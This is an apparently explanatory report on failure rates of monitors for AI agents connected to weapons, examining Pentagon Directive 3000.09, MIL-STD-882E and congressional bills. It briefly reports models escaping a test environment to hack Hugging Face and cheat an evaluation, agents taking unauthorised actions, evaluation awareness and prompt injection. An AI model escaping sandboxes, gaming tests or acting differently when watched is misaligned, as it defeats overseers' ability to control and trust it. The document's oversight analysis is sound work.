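# Can monitors on weapons-connected AI agents be shown to fail almost never?

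## AI agents with access to weapons, and what a near-zero failure rate means

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model like the one behind ChatGPT, carries out a task by taking actions as well as writing answers. Armed forces have begun to connect these agents to the networks that find targets, direct weapons and pass orders. Some actions an agent can take on these networks are irreversible, so designers can pair it with a monitor that checks its actions and can stop them. The system's safety depends on how rarely the agent and monitor fail together, and on whether anyone can show this before the system goes into service.

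### How an agent reaches a weapon

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding", software that gives the model tools. A tool is any function the scaffolding can run for the model, such as a database search, an email or a command to a drone. The scaffolding gives the model a goal and a written description of each tool. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. The cycle is the same when the tool is a weapon. A model that can book a flight through an airline's software interface can also fill in the fields of a launcher's interface, once someone has connected the model to it.

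Scout AI (2026), a US defence start-up, demonstrated weapons-connected AI agents on real vehicles in California. Its Fury Orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and tool definitions and generates commands in the format the vehicle already accepts. A commander enters an objective, and the system returns a plan for approval before it starts. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) then delegated the mission to models about a tenth that size aboard a ground vehicle and several drones. One drone blew up an unarmed truck without real-time human intervention. Scout AI describes the operator as "in the loop" throughout, which can be consistent with this account because a person approved the plan and software ordered the explosion.

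More often, a layer of command software will stand between the agent and the weapon. This software merges sensor feeds into one picture, assigns targets and passes tasks to units. The Pentagon's main example is the Maven Smart System, which uses technology from the company Palantir. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the decision to kill is moving into this layer. It argues that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, should cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, even if the agent runs on a server far from any munition.

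A weapons-connected agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, at least one of which can direct, release or disable a weapon. Its monitor is a person, a program or a second AI model that checks the agent's actions and can block or flag them. The monitoring protocol specifies what the monitor sees, when it acts and what happens when it raises an alarm. Under a strict protocol, the scaffolding holds each proposed action until the monitor approves it. A looser protocol lets actions go ahead and has the monitor review the record afterwards, which may be good enough for a mistaken file edit but cannot prevent a missile launch.

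A catastrophic action is a single action whose harm nobody can undo, such as an unintended lethal strike. It is an unmonitored catastrophic action if it takes effect because no monitor stopped it in time, even if a monitor examined it and wrongly let it pass.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) already requires AI in national security to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. It sets no numerical limit on how often the monitoring may fail.

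### What the Pentagon has announced

In January 2026, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, named seven priority projects in its AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, covers AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The department launched Agent Network on June 25. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* lists its first uses as military decision-making and predictive targeting.

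The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, called Agent Network "an interoperable network of AI agents" that keeps human judgment at the centre of every targeting decision. The department said the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

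Bloomberg News reported the same day, in an article that NDTV republished, that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. It is unclassified but unpublished, so the public knows it only through Bloomberg's quotations. According to the doctrine, a human initiates actions in current practice. A new chapter describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also contains cautions, including a warning against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

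The official was speaking of present systems and the chapter concerns future ones, so the two do not contradict each other, but they give the human different jobs. An officer who initiates a strike needs a reason to fire, while one who monitors a strike has to find a reason to stop it in whatever time the system leaves. The monitoring officer therefore has a failure rate, like any other monitor. A similar problem may already apply to Agent Network, where a commander can reject an option that arrives within seconds but can hardly redo the analysis behind it at the same speed.

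The Army wants even less supervision for one class of agent. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes ECHOTRIBBLE, an Army Cyber Command program for agents that move through enemy networks and "neutralize" targets by disabling or deleting them. The project page calls for a tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). The agents are to report back as little as possible so that they stay hidden, which would leave a monitor on the Army's side with very little to look at. It is not publicly known whether a working version exists.

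### Error, unwanted aims and manipulation

A weapons-connected agent can take a catastrophic action because it makes a mistake, because it pursues an aim its operators did not give it, or because an enemy manipulates it.

Error is the most familiar kind of failure. An air-defence agent might mistake an airliner for a missile, or pick the wrong one of two similar tracks. A similar error occurred in 2026, when Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills. A model told to attack a fictional company broke into a real one with the same name. The test environment should have had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left it connected, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026). Anthropic found no indication that the model was trying to cheat.

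OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had tried to cheat on an evaluation. They escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, where they had worked out that the answers were stored. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that a British safety evaluation had also found agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unauthorised actions online. Neither case involved a weapon, and neither provides a rate that could be applied to a military system, but they show that the worry about unwanted aims is not purely theoretical.

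Manipulation involves an adversary. NIST's notice covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, as well as corrupted training data and planted backdoors. NIST staff have shown that attackers can hijack agents. An attacker might try to manipulate an air-defence agent with a forged message in an intelligence feed or a false identification signal from an aircraft.

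When the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012, its list of possible causes of failure already included human error, software coding errors and enemy cyber attacks, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. NIST adds another possible cause, a model that pursues misaligned objectives even though nobody has compromised it.

How well testers can measure an agent's failure rate depends on what causes the failures. They can estimate how often it errs by running it through many situations like those it will meet in service. An enemy makes this estimate unreliable by searching for an input that makes the agent fail and then reusing it. An agent with an aim of its own might also make it unreliable by behaving well whenever it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Any single failure rate that a commander accepts has to cover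 all three causes.

### A hypothetical fleet and its denominators

Suppose a military fields a fleet of AI air-defence assistants. They read radar tracks, judge which ones are hostile, assign interceptors, and can order a launch or hold one back. Together they take 1,000 consequential actions a day, meaning ones that change what a weapon does or is about to do. Over ten years that comes to 1,000 × 365 × 10 = 3.65 million actions.

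The fleet is hypothetical, but real operations could reach its daily count. Stanley said in May 2026 that US forces had used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, according to a Fudan University summary of a report in Breaking Defense. That is about 340 targets a day, and each target may require several actions. A real air-defence fleet would have quiet years and very busy weeks, but assuming a constant 1,000 a day keeps the arithmetic simple.

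Suppose the authorities set a tolerance, the highest failure rate they will accept, of one in a million, a number with a long history in military safety standards. The rate is meaningless until they specify its denominator.

Take it first as one unmonitored catastrophic action per million actions. The expected number in ten years is 3.65 million × 0.000001 = 3.65. If each action fails or succeeds independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure among N actions, each with failure probability p, is

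1 − (1 − p)^N

which for these values is about 0.97. A fleet that meets its tolerance exactly would still have a 97% chance of at least one unintended strike or comparable disaster during its service life.

If the tolerance is a one-in-a-million chance of any failure in the ten years, the permitted rate per action is roughly one millionth divided by 3.65 million, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹³. That is 2.7 failures per 10 trillion actions. A daily tolerance gives a rate in between.

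| "One in a million" per… | Highest failure rate per action | Expected failures in ten years | Chance of at least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| action | 1 in a million | 3.65 | 97% |
| day, whole fleet | 1 in a billion | 0.00365 | 0.4% |
| ten years, whole fleet | 2.7 in 10 trillion | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |

The standard in the bottom row is 3.65 million times as strict as the one in the top row, although an official could describe either as "a one-in-a-million risk". Fleet size also matters, because if the military doubles the number of assistants and the rate per action stays the same, the expected number of disasters doubles.

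The assumption that failures are independent may be wrong. A faulty software update would reach every assistant in the fleet at about the same time, and an enemy who finds a working trick will use it repeatedly, so failures would come in clusters. At a given average rate per action, clustering leaves the expected number of failures at 3.65 but lowers the chance of any failure, because more of them fall on the same few days. This offers little reassurance for air defence, since several friendly aircraft could be lost on one of those days.

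### Splitting the rate between agent and monitor

Two quantities determine how often unmonitored catastrophic actions occur. The attempt rate is how often the agent tries a catastrophic action, whether by error or by intent. The miss rate is the share of those attempts that the monitor fails to stop. The rate per action is their product:

unmonitored catastrophic actions per action = attempt rate × miss rate

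Suppose the agent attempts a catastrophic action once in 10,000 actions, or once every ten days across the fleet, and the monitor misses 1% of attempts. One action in a million is then a catastrophic one that the monitor misses, which is the top row of the table. To reach the bottom row with the same agent, the monitor could miss only 2.7 attempts in a billion. With the same monitor, the agent could make only 2.7 attempts per 100 billion actions. Improving both would make each target less extreme, but both rates would then have to be shown to be small.

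The multiplication is valid only if the miss rate is averaged over the same mix of attempts that the agent will actually make. Otherwise the result is unreliable, however precise it is. For example, a monitor that catches 99% of clumsy errors may catch far fewer of the actions that an enemy, or the agent itself, has shaped to look routine.

A monitor could bring its miss rate to zero by blocking everything, so its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags, also matters. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the fleet's monitor would flag about ten harmless actions a day, or some 100 for every real attempt in the example above. Officers who review those alarms would learn that nearly all are mistaken, and might start to approve flagged actions without checking them. Blocking every flagged action could also kill people, because some of the harmless actions are launches against real incoming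 missiles.

Failure rates this low are hard to confirm by testing. Jacobs cites Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, on how hard it is to verify that such models behave reliably. Suppose testers run 10,000 realistic, independent actions and see no unmonitored catastrophic action. If the system's true failure rate were one in a million per action, they would see this result 99% of the time. If it were one in 100,000, they would see it 90% of the time. Even at one in 10,000, which in service would average one disaster every ten days, they would see it more than a third of the time.

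## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

For some autonomous weapons in the US military, Directive 3000.09 gives three senior Pentagon officials the job of deciding whether a test result like this is good enough to put the weapon into service. They must approve the weapon before its development and again before its first operational use. Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version of the directive in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it in January 2023. President Trump ordered a further update in June 2026, due by about 3 September, but no new text had appeared in public by early December, so this section uses the 2023 version.

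The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office that receives requests for review, told reporters that the directive "lays out requirements" and that the 2023 rewrite was not a major policy change, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and called the new text an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

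### Which weapons need approval

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire, as long as the operator keeps control of the selection.

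Autonomous weapons need senior review unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a weapon before formal development, which for a major program starts at a decision point called Milestone B. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so a program cannot avoid the second approval by keeping its weapon in the prototype stage.

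Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the review. So are weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel (objects rather than people), such as some forms of electronic attack. The remaining exemptions are for defence. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon may engage materiel targets to stop sudden or massed attacks on staffed installations and crewed platforms. A ship's automatic guns, for example, have to fire at an incoming missile faster than an officer could approve each shot. An operator-supervised weapon may also protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. The defensive exemption in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was narrower and did not mention uncrewed vehicles or weapons that protect a base from elsewhere on a network.

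A program that relies on an exemption is supposed to document why the exemption applies. A working group of officials from across the Pentagon can advise on doubtful cases, but only when a service or agency asks.

### What the reviewers must verify

At the development stage, the three officials mostly check a design and a set of plans. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must be designed to keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, and to stop or consult the operator if it cannot. The design must also account for risks to non-targets and minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The program needs a preliminary legal review and a test plan whose standard matches the harm an unintended engagement could do. An unintended engagement is the use of force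 against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If the weapon uses AI, the program also needs a plan for meeting the department's AI ethical principles.

"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon, and human judgment does not require manual control of the weapon.

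Before the officials approve a weapon for fielding, its controls, training and doctrine must have been shown to let operators exercise judgment in practice. Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures must be in place, operators must be able to switch the weapon's functions on and off, and lawyers must have finished their review. The directive's wording is stricter about repair than about reliability. Tests must have "demonstrated" that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, but they need only "assess" its reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, in a way that fits the possible consequences.

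Section 3 of the directive sets testing requirements for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior review. Testers must run development tests, then operational tests under realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. They must also repeat cyber tests, analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", check that any AI meets its own design requirements for robustness, and confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data.

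These rules address two of the three causes of failure described earlier reasonably well. Realistic trials reveal errors, and adaptive adversaries stand in for an enemy who tries to manipulate the agent. The rules address the third cause, an agent with an aim of its own, less well. The analysis of emergent behaviour could reveal such an aim, but the directive does not require testers to check whether a model can recognise a test and behave differently in it. The directive also does not require a monitor that checks each action before it takes effect. Operators must be able to deactivate a weapon, but this is a weaker safeguard. A program could pass both approvals without ever measuring a miss rate.

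### "Sufficient confidence"

The directive attaches no failure rate to any of these checks. In 2012 the department wrote that testing, training and doctrine "will ensure" that the weapons work as anticipated and are robust enough to minimise failures. In the 2023 version, the same measures provide "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more accurate, because no finite number of trials can rule out a rare failure. But a statistical claim of confidence needs a maximum acceptable failure rate and a confidence level, and the directive contains neither.

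The glossary defines minimising failure as making unintended engagements rare and limited enough to reach "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. The caveat is sensible for air defence, where a weapon that never fired would stop no missiles. But the glossary leaves open who decides which level is acceptable, and whether they state it per action, per day or per service life.

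Numerical standards could come from the under secretary for research and engineering, who oversees the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. That phrase was added in 2023, and nearly four years later no such threshold appears to be public. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons. For AI, the official helps write testable requirements for the ethical principles, one of which is reliability within defined uses. The directive does refer designers to Military Standard 882E, a system-safety standard that uses numbers.

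It makes some sense to leave a failure rate out of a general policy, because a radar jammer and a missile battery can do very different amounts of harm. One rate for both would be too strict or too loose, and each program can set its own in its requirements. But without a rate in the policy, officials can approve a weapon on weak evidence without breaking any rule. Suppose testers run the 10,000 actions from the earlier example without a failure. The 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. A fleet that takes 1,000 consequential actions a day would then have a disaster every three or four days if its failure rate were at that bound. The directive does not require anyone to present the result to officials this way, though they would surely balk if someone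 did.

### Where the air-defence fleet would fall

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. A weapon doesn't need the review if an earlier approval covers it or if any of the exemptions applies. Whether the hypothetical air-defence assistants need it depends mostly on how the military connects them.

| How the military uses the assistant | Likely category | Senior review? | Testing under the directive? |
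|---|---|---|---|
| It advises officers, who enter every order in a separate system | Arguably not a weapon system | No | No |
| It proposes targets, and an operator selects each one | Semi-autonomous weapon | No | Yes |
| It orders launches to defend a staffed base or a ship, and an operator can stop it in time | Exempt defensive weapon | No | Yes |
| It orders the same launches, and no operator can stop it in time | Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes |
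| It orders strikes on the enemy's launchers | Autonomous weapon | Yes | Yes |

The fleet as described, which judges radar tracks and can order a launch, would most naturally count as an exempt defensive weapon. It could take its 3.65 million actions over ten years without the three officials ever having to review it.

That exemption assumes that the operator can stop a bad launch. By definition, an operator-supervised weapon lets people intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even when the weapon has failed. But the exemption also removes the senior officials who might have asked for proof that operators can do this. On an average day, the operators of the whole fleet would together face one consequential action every 86 seconds. In a massed attack, which the exemption is meant for, hundreds might come within minutes, and the operators' miss rate would presumably be highest.

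The restriction to materiel targets also protects people less than it appears to. An aircraft is materiel, but it can have people in it. The exemption depends on what the military intends the weapon to engage, so the restriction does not protect the crew of a friendly jet that the weapon mistakes for a missile.

An agent can easily move between these categories. An engineer may only have to change a permission in the scaffolding to turn an assistant that proposes targets into one that orders launches. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval to modify or use a weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. Enforcing this rule for an agent would mean controlling who can edit its settings.

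### Whether targeting software is a weapon

The directive, including its testing rules, applies only to weapon systems. It does not define "weapon system" and relies on the department's general dictionary. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities. An official said in 2023 that the original policy had left them out and that other policies govern them (DefenseScoop, 2023). The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents, which are meant for attacks on enemy networks, would probably fall outside the directive.

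Software that recommends or sequences strikes is a harder case. CSIS argues that the AI-enabled kill chain is itself a weapon system, and that the Pentagon should change its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to reflect this, then update its regulation, doctrine and training to match. By contrast, the Pentagon said in a statement to Bloomberg, carried by NDTV, that its AI never selects or strikes targets autonomously. If so, Agent Network is at most semi-autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also sees a gap, because people disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means, but would update the present definitions and keep their structure.

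If the Pentagon classified a targeting agent as a weapon system, the agent would be subject to the testing rules of section 3, but it would not need review by senior officials as long as a person formally selected each target. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly allows software to cue potential targets to operators and to prioritise the ones they select. To require senior review for such agents, the Pentagon would also have to revisit its definition of selection. If an agent reduces 2,000 tracks to a list of 20 and an officer approves the list in a minute, the officer has selected the targets under the current definition, although the agent did most of the choosing.

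A very broad definition also has drawbacks, because weather forecasts, maps and translations all contribute to strikes, and three senior officials cannot review every program in a headquarters. For estimating failure rates, the definition matters less than whether someone independently checks the software's output before a weapon fires. Without that check, errors in the software carry through to the strike, however the department classifies the software.

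### Model updates and monitoring after fielding

If the fleet passed senior review, the approval would also cover later versions, unless their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to fall outside what the officials approved. Companies replace their AI models often, so it matters a great deal whether a new model counts as a substantial change.

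The directive does not settle whether a retrained model needs new approval. A program manager could argue that it doesn't, because the model has the same architecture, tools and job as the old one. A tester could reply that retraining changes the parameters that the model's behaviour depends on, so a failure rate measured on the old model may be wrong for the new one. The tester has the better argument about evidence, but the directive's wording may favour the manager, particularly if the original approval was broad.

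Retesting is a separate obligation and easier to trigger. After initial operational testing, changes to a system must undergo "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features still work, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides what is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service reads this as covering changes that come from machine learning. However, the detailed rules suit conventional software better. Testers look for new "operating states" and for changes in the matrix of possible transitions between them. An agent's scaffolding may have such states, but a large language model has no list of them that testers could compare before and after an update.

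The directive also makes rapid reprogramming a condition of fielding, and frequent updates limit the evidence that can be gathered on each model. If the fleet received a new model every month, and results from one model did not count for the next, each model would take about 30,000 actions before being replaced. A month without a failure would still leave a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 10,000. Even after ten years, no model would have taken enough actions to support a claim of one in a million.

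NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum in September 2026 on counter-drone systems, which are closely related to the hypothetical fleet. It bars the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. This avoids duplicate work when two services buy the same equipment. But the rule could be circular for a new AI model, because a review may be the only way to find out whether the change has created new risk.

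The other safeguard after fielding is a "monitoring regime", which senior officials must confirm is in place before they approve the system. It has to identify and address changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way people use the system that could contribute to failures. It should also catch design changes that call for more tests. It might detect that the fleet now faces a new type of drone, or that a radar upgrade has altered the data. It does not check individual actions and could not stop a bad launch. Even this slower monitoring is not assured in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that, in a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment.

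### Waivers and past reviews

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Any one of the four officials who share the reviews can request a waiver. A waiver removes the officials' approvals and all the checks they would have made, but the testing rules in section 3 still apply. In 2012 the department specified that no waiver could remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such limit, although another paragraph still makes the military services responsible for legal reviews. The clause also doesn't set an expiry date for waivers or require a review once the emergency is over.

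Congress has since required the Pentagon to report waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Within 30 days of issuing a waiver, the secretary of defense must send the defence committees the rationale for it, its expected duration and a description of the weapon or technology. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The weapon may already be in use by the time the committees read the notice. Two earlier laws require the Pentagon to notify the committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and to report annually until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

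Very little is public about the reviews. In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one. In August 2023 a senior defence official told DefenseScoop (2023) that the process had started, but declined to give details because they were classified. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. No system appears to be publicly known to have passed or failed the review, so outsiders cannot use past decisions to work out what failure rate, if any, officials have treated as acceptable.

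### The overdue revision and the bills in Congress

NSPM-11 gave the secretary of defense 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle. The new text must respect the chain of command and follow the memorandum's general policy, which calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. NSPM-11 does not require the update to set a failure rate.

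The Pentagon could have finished the update without publishing it, since the law requires it to tell only the congressional committees. A numerical standard might also come from the standard methods for testing AI in national security that the White House has ordered. These are due about 3 October, but the agencies may classify them. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the command is to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027.

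The most detailed proposal on review in Congress is the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced in June. It would write much of the directive's checklist into law and extend it from autonomous weapons to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the department develops or fields. Each system would need a new verification every three years. The working group would have to issue safety standards. The bill contains no numerical failure rate, and the research under secretary alone would verify systems, consulting the vice chairman before they are fielded.

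The bill's wider scope might cover targeting software, because an agent on a command network could be an AI capability without being a weapon. But the bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence capability", and its exceptions include autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Read literally, that exception would remove much of what the wider scope adds.

The air-defence fleet would also face fewer checks under the bill than under the directive. The bill exempts any operator-supervised weapon that engages materiel targets to intercept sudden or massed attacks, even if it is not defending a staffed base or a crewed platform. The bill's testing rules apply only to systems covered by its general policy, which leaves out exempt weapons, while the directive still applies its testing rules to the weapons it exempts. Unless the Pentagon kept the directive's section 3 alongside the new law,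 the fleet could lose the only checks it now has to pass.

Another exception is for weapons without continuous human monitoring. The secretary could use one after a review found it safer and more reliable for the job than verified alternatives under continuous supervision, provided that no defence committee objected within 30 days. This comparative standard would still require estimates of two failure rates, but if the alternative fails fairly often, it is easier to show that the weapon fails less often than to show that it almost never fails.

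The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the existing review process into law and add testing criteria. It would also require ways for people to supervise and stop a weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The office of the director of operational test and evaluation would have to confirm that systems work against adaptive adversaries. The Pentagon has asked this year to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

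The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be the most useful provision for weapons-connected agents, because a near miss is often a catastrophic action that the agent attempted and a monitor caught. Analysts could begin to estimate the attempt rate in real service if they had counts of near misses and of total actions.

None of this is law yet. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. The Senate failed to open debate on its version that month and had not returned to it by 17 November, when Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported that committee staff were still negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and Congress starts again under Democratic control, with Reed in line to chair the Senate committee.

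## The military's numerical safety standards, from one in a million to one in a billion

Military Standard 882E, which Directive 3000.09 requires designers to follow, is the Pentagon's general method for finding hazards in its equipment and deciding which risks to accept. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the full text of the standard, generally classifies a mishap as "improbable" if its chance is below one in a million. American nuclear weapons must meet a stricter limit of one accidental detonation in a billion weapon lifetimes. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm that figure directly, so the weapons laboratories use the design to argue that the weapons meet it.

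### Severity, probability and who accepts the risk

Under the standard, safety engineers list a system's hazards and rate the severity and probability of the mishap each one could cause. The highest severity category is Catastrophic, followed by Critical, Marginal and Negligible. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, disable someone totally and permanently, do significant and irreversible environmental damage, or cost $10 million or more. An unintended lethal strike is therefore Catastrophic, and shooting down an airliner with 300 people aboard gets the same severity rating as killing one soldier.

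The probability levels are Frequent, Probable, Occasional, Remote and Improbable, plus Eliminated for hazards that engineers have removed. The standard's main text describes the levels in words and gives a number only for Improbable, the one-in-a-million threshold. An appendix gives example figures for the rest: Frequent means a probability of at least one in ten, Probable at least one in 100, Occasional at least one in 1,000 and Remote at least one in a million.

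A matrix combines the two ratings. A Catastrophic mishap is a High risk if it is Occasional or more likely, a Serious risk if Remote, and a Medium risk if Improbable. It is never a Low risk, however small the probability.

Under the standard, the Pentagon's acquisition rules determine who may accept each risk. A program manager can accept Medium and Low risks. A program executive officer, who oversees several programs, accepts Serious ones, and the acquisition executive of the military service accepts High ones. A representative of the command that will use the system must formally agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

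The rating determines who has to sign, and it depends on the denominator. The appendix allows programs to count mishaps per item's life, per missile firing, per flight hour or per year of service, among other options, as long as they document the choice. Suppose the air-defence fleet consists of 100 assistants, and slightly fewer than one action in a million is both catastrophic and unmonitored.

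| Denominator | Probability | Level | Risk | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Just under 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium | Program manager |
| One assistant's ten-year life | About 3.6% | Probable | High | Service acquisition executive |
| The whole fleet's ten-year life | About 97% | Frequent | High | Service acquisition executive |

All three rows describe the same fleet with the same expected number of disasters, between three and four. A program manager who calculates the risk per action could accept it without asking anyone more senior.

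Counting per action can also make weak test results look better than they are. A program with no failures in 10,000 test actions, as in the earlier example, could then rate a disaster Remote on the appendix's scale, even though that result is compatible with a disaster every three or four days.

### Why the standard treats software differently

Engineers can often use service records to estimate how likely a piece of hardware is to fail, because parts such as relays and pumps wear out, many copies are in use, and each copy breaks at its own time. Software, which doesn't wear out, fails when it receives an input that its designers handled wrongly, and every copy given that input fails in the same way.

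Under the Department of Defense standard, risk assessment for software "cannot rely solely on the risk severity and probability", because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and cannot be derived from historical data.

Engineers instead rate how much control the software has over hazardous equipment. This control category and the severity together determine the "level of rigor", which is how deeply they must analyze and test the software. For software whose failure could be Catastrophic, the scheme works as follows.

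| Control category | What the software does | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can intervene in time | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls the equipment while independent safeguards have time to intervene, or displays a warning that an operator must act on at once | Same as category 1 |
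| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Same, without code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no mishap follows if the operator does nothing | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | None |

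Finishing this work gives engineers more confidence that the software does what its requirements specify, and it should leave fewer faults behind, but it doesn't produce a failure rate. The standard's list of tasks is a few lines long. A briefing published by NDIA, a defence industry association, points out that the list doesn't detail the analyses or evidence a program has to produce. The services tried to supply this detail in the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

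### Classifying the air-defence agent and its monitor

The standard can apply to any defence system whose contract requires it, so it could cover an agent that only recommends targets, which Directive 3000.09 might not. The air-defence assistant is in category 1 if nobody can intervene in time to stop a launch. If an officer or an independent device has time to stop it, the assistant moves to category 2, but the required work stays the same. Category 3 would require someone or something else to complete each launch command, as well as redundant, independent safeguards against every hazardous condition the program's engineers have defined. A single AI monitor that approves each action could complete the command, but it would not provide the required redundancy.

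The monitor needs its own rating, because the standard treats anything installed to mitigate a Catastrophic hazard as safety-critical. A monitor that raises an alarm for an officer fits category 2, which includes displays whose failure would "allow, or fail to prevent" a mishap. A monitor that blocks launches automatically, with no other safeguard behind it, arguably belongs in category 1. Either way, a program that adds an AI monitor to its agent has two neural networks that need the highest level of rigor.

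The standard also ranks safeguards by effectiveness. The best option is to design out the hazard, for example by giving an assistant no launch tool. The next best is a design change that makes a mishap less likely or less severe, followed by engineered devices that interrupt it, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. A monitor that blocks launches is an engineered device, while one that only alerts an officer is a warning device. A written instruction to the agent not to fire on friendly aircraft is closest to a procedure. Engineers are supposed to avoid relying on procedures and training alone when a mishap could be Catastrophic.

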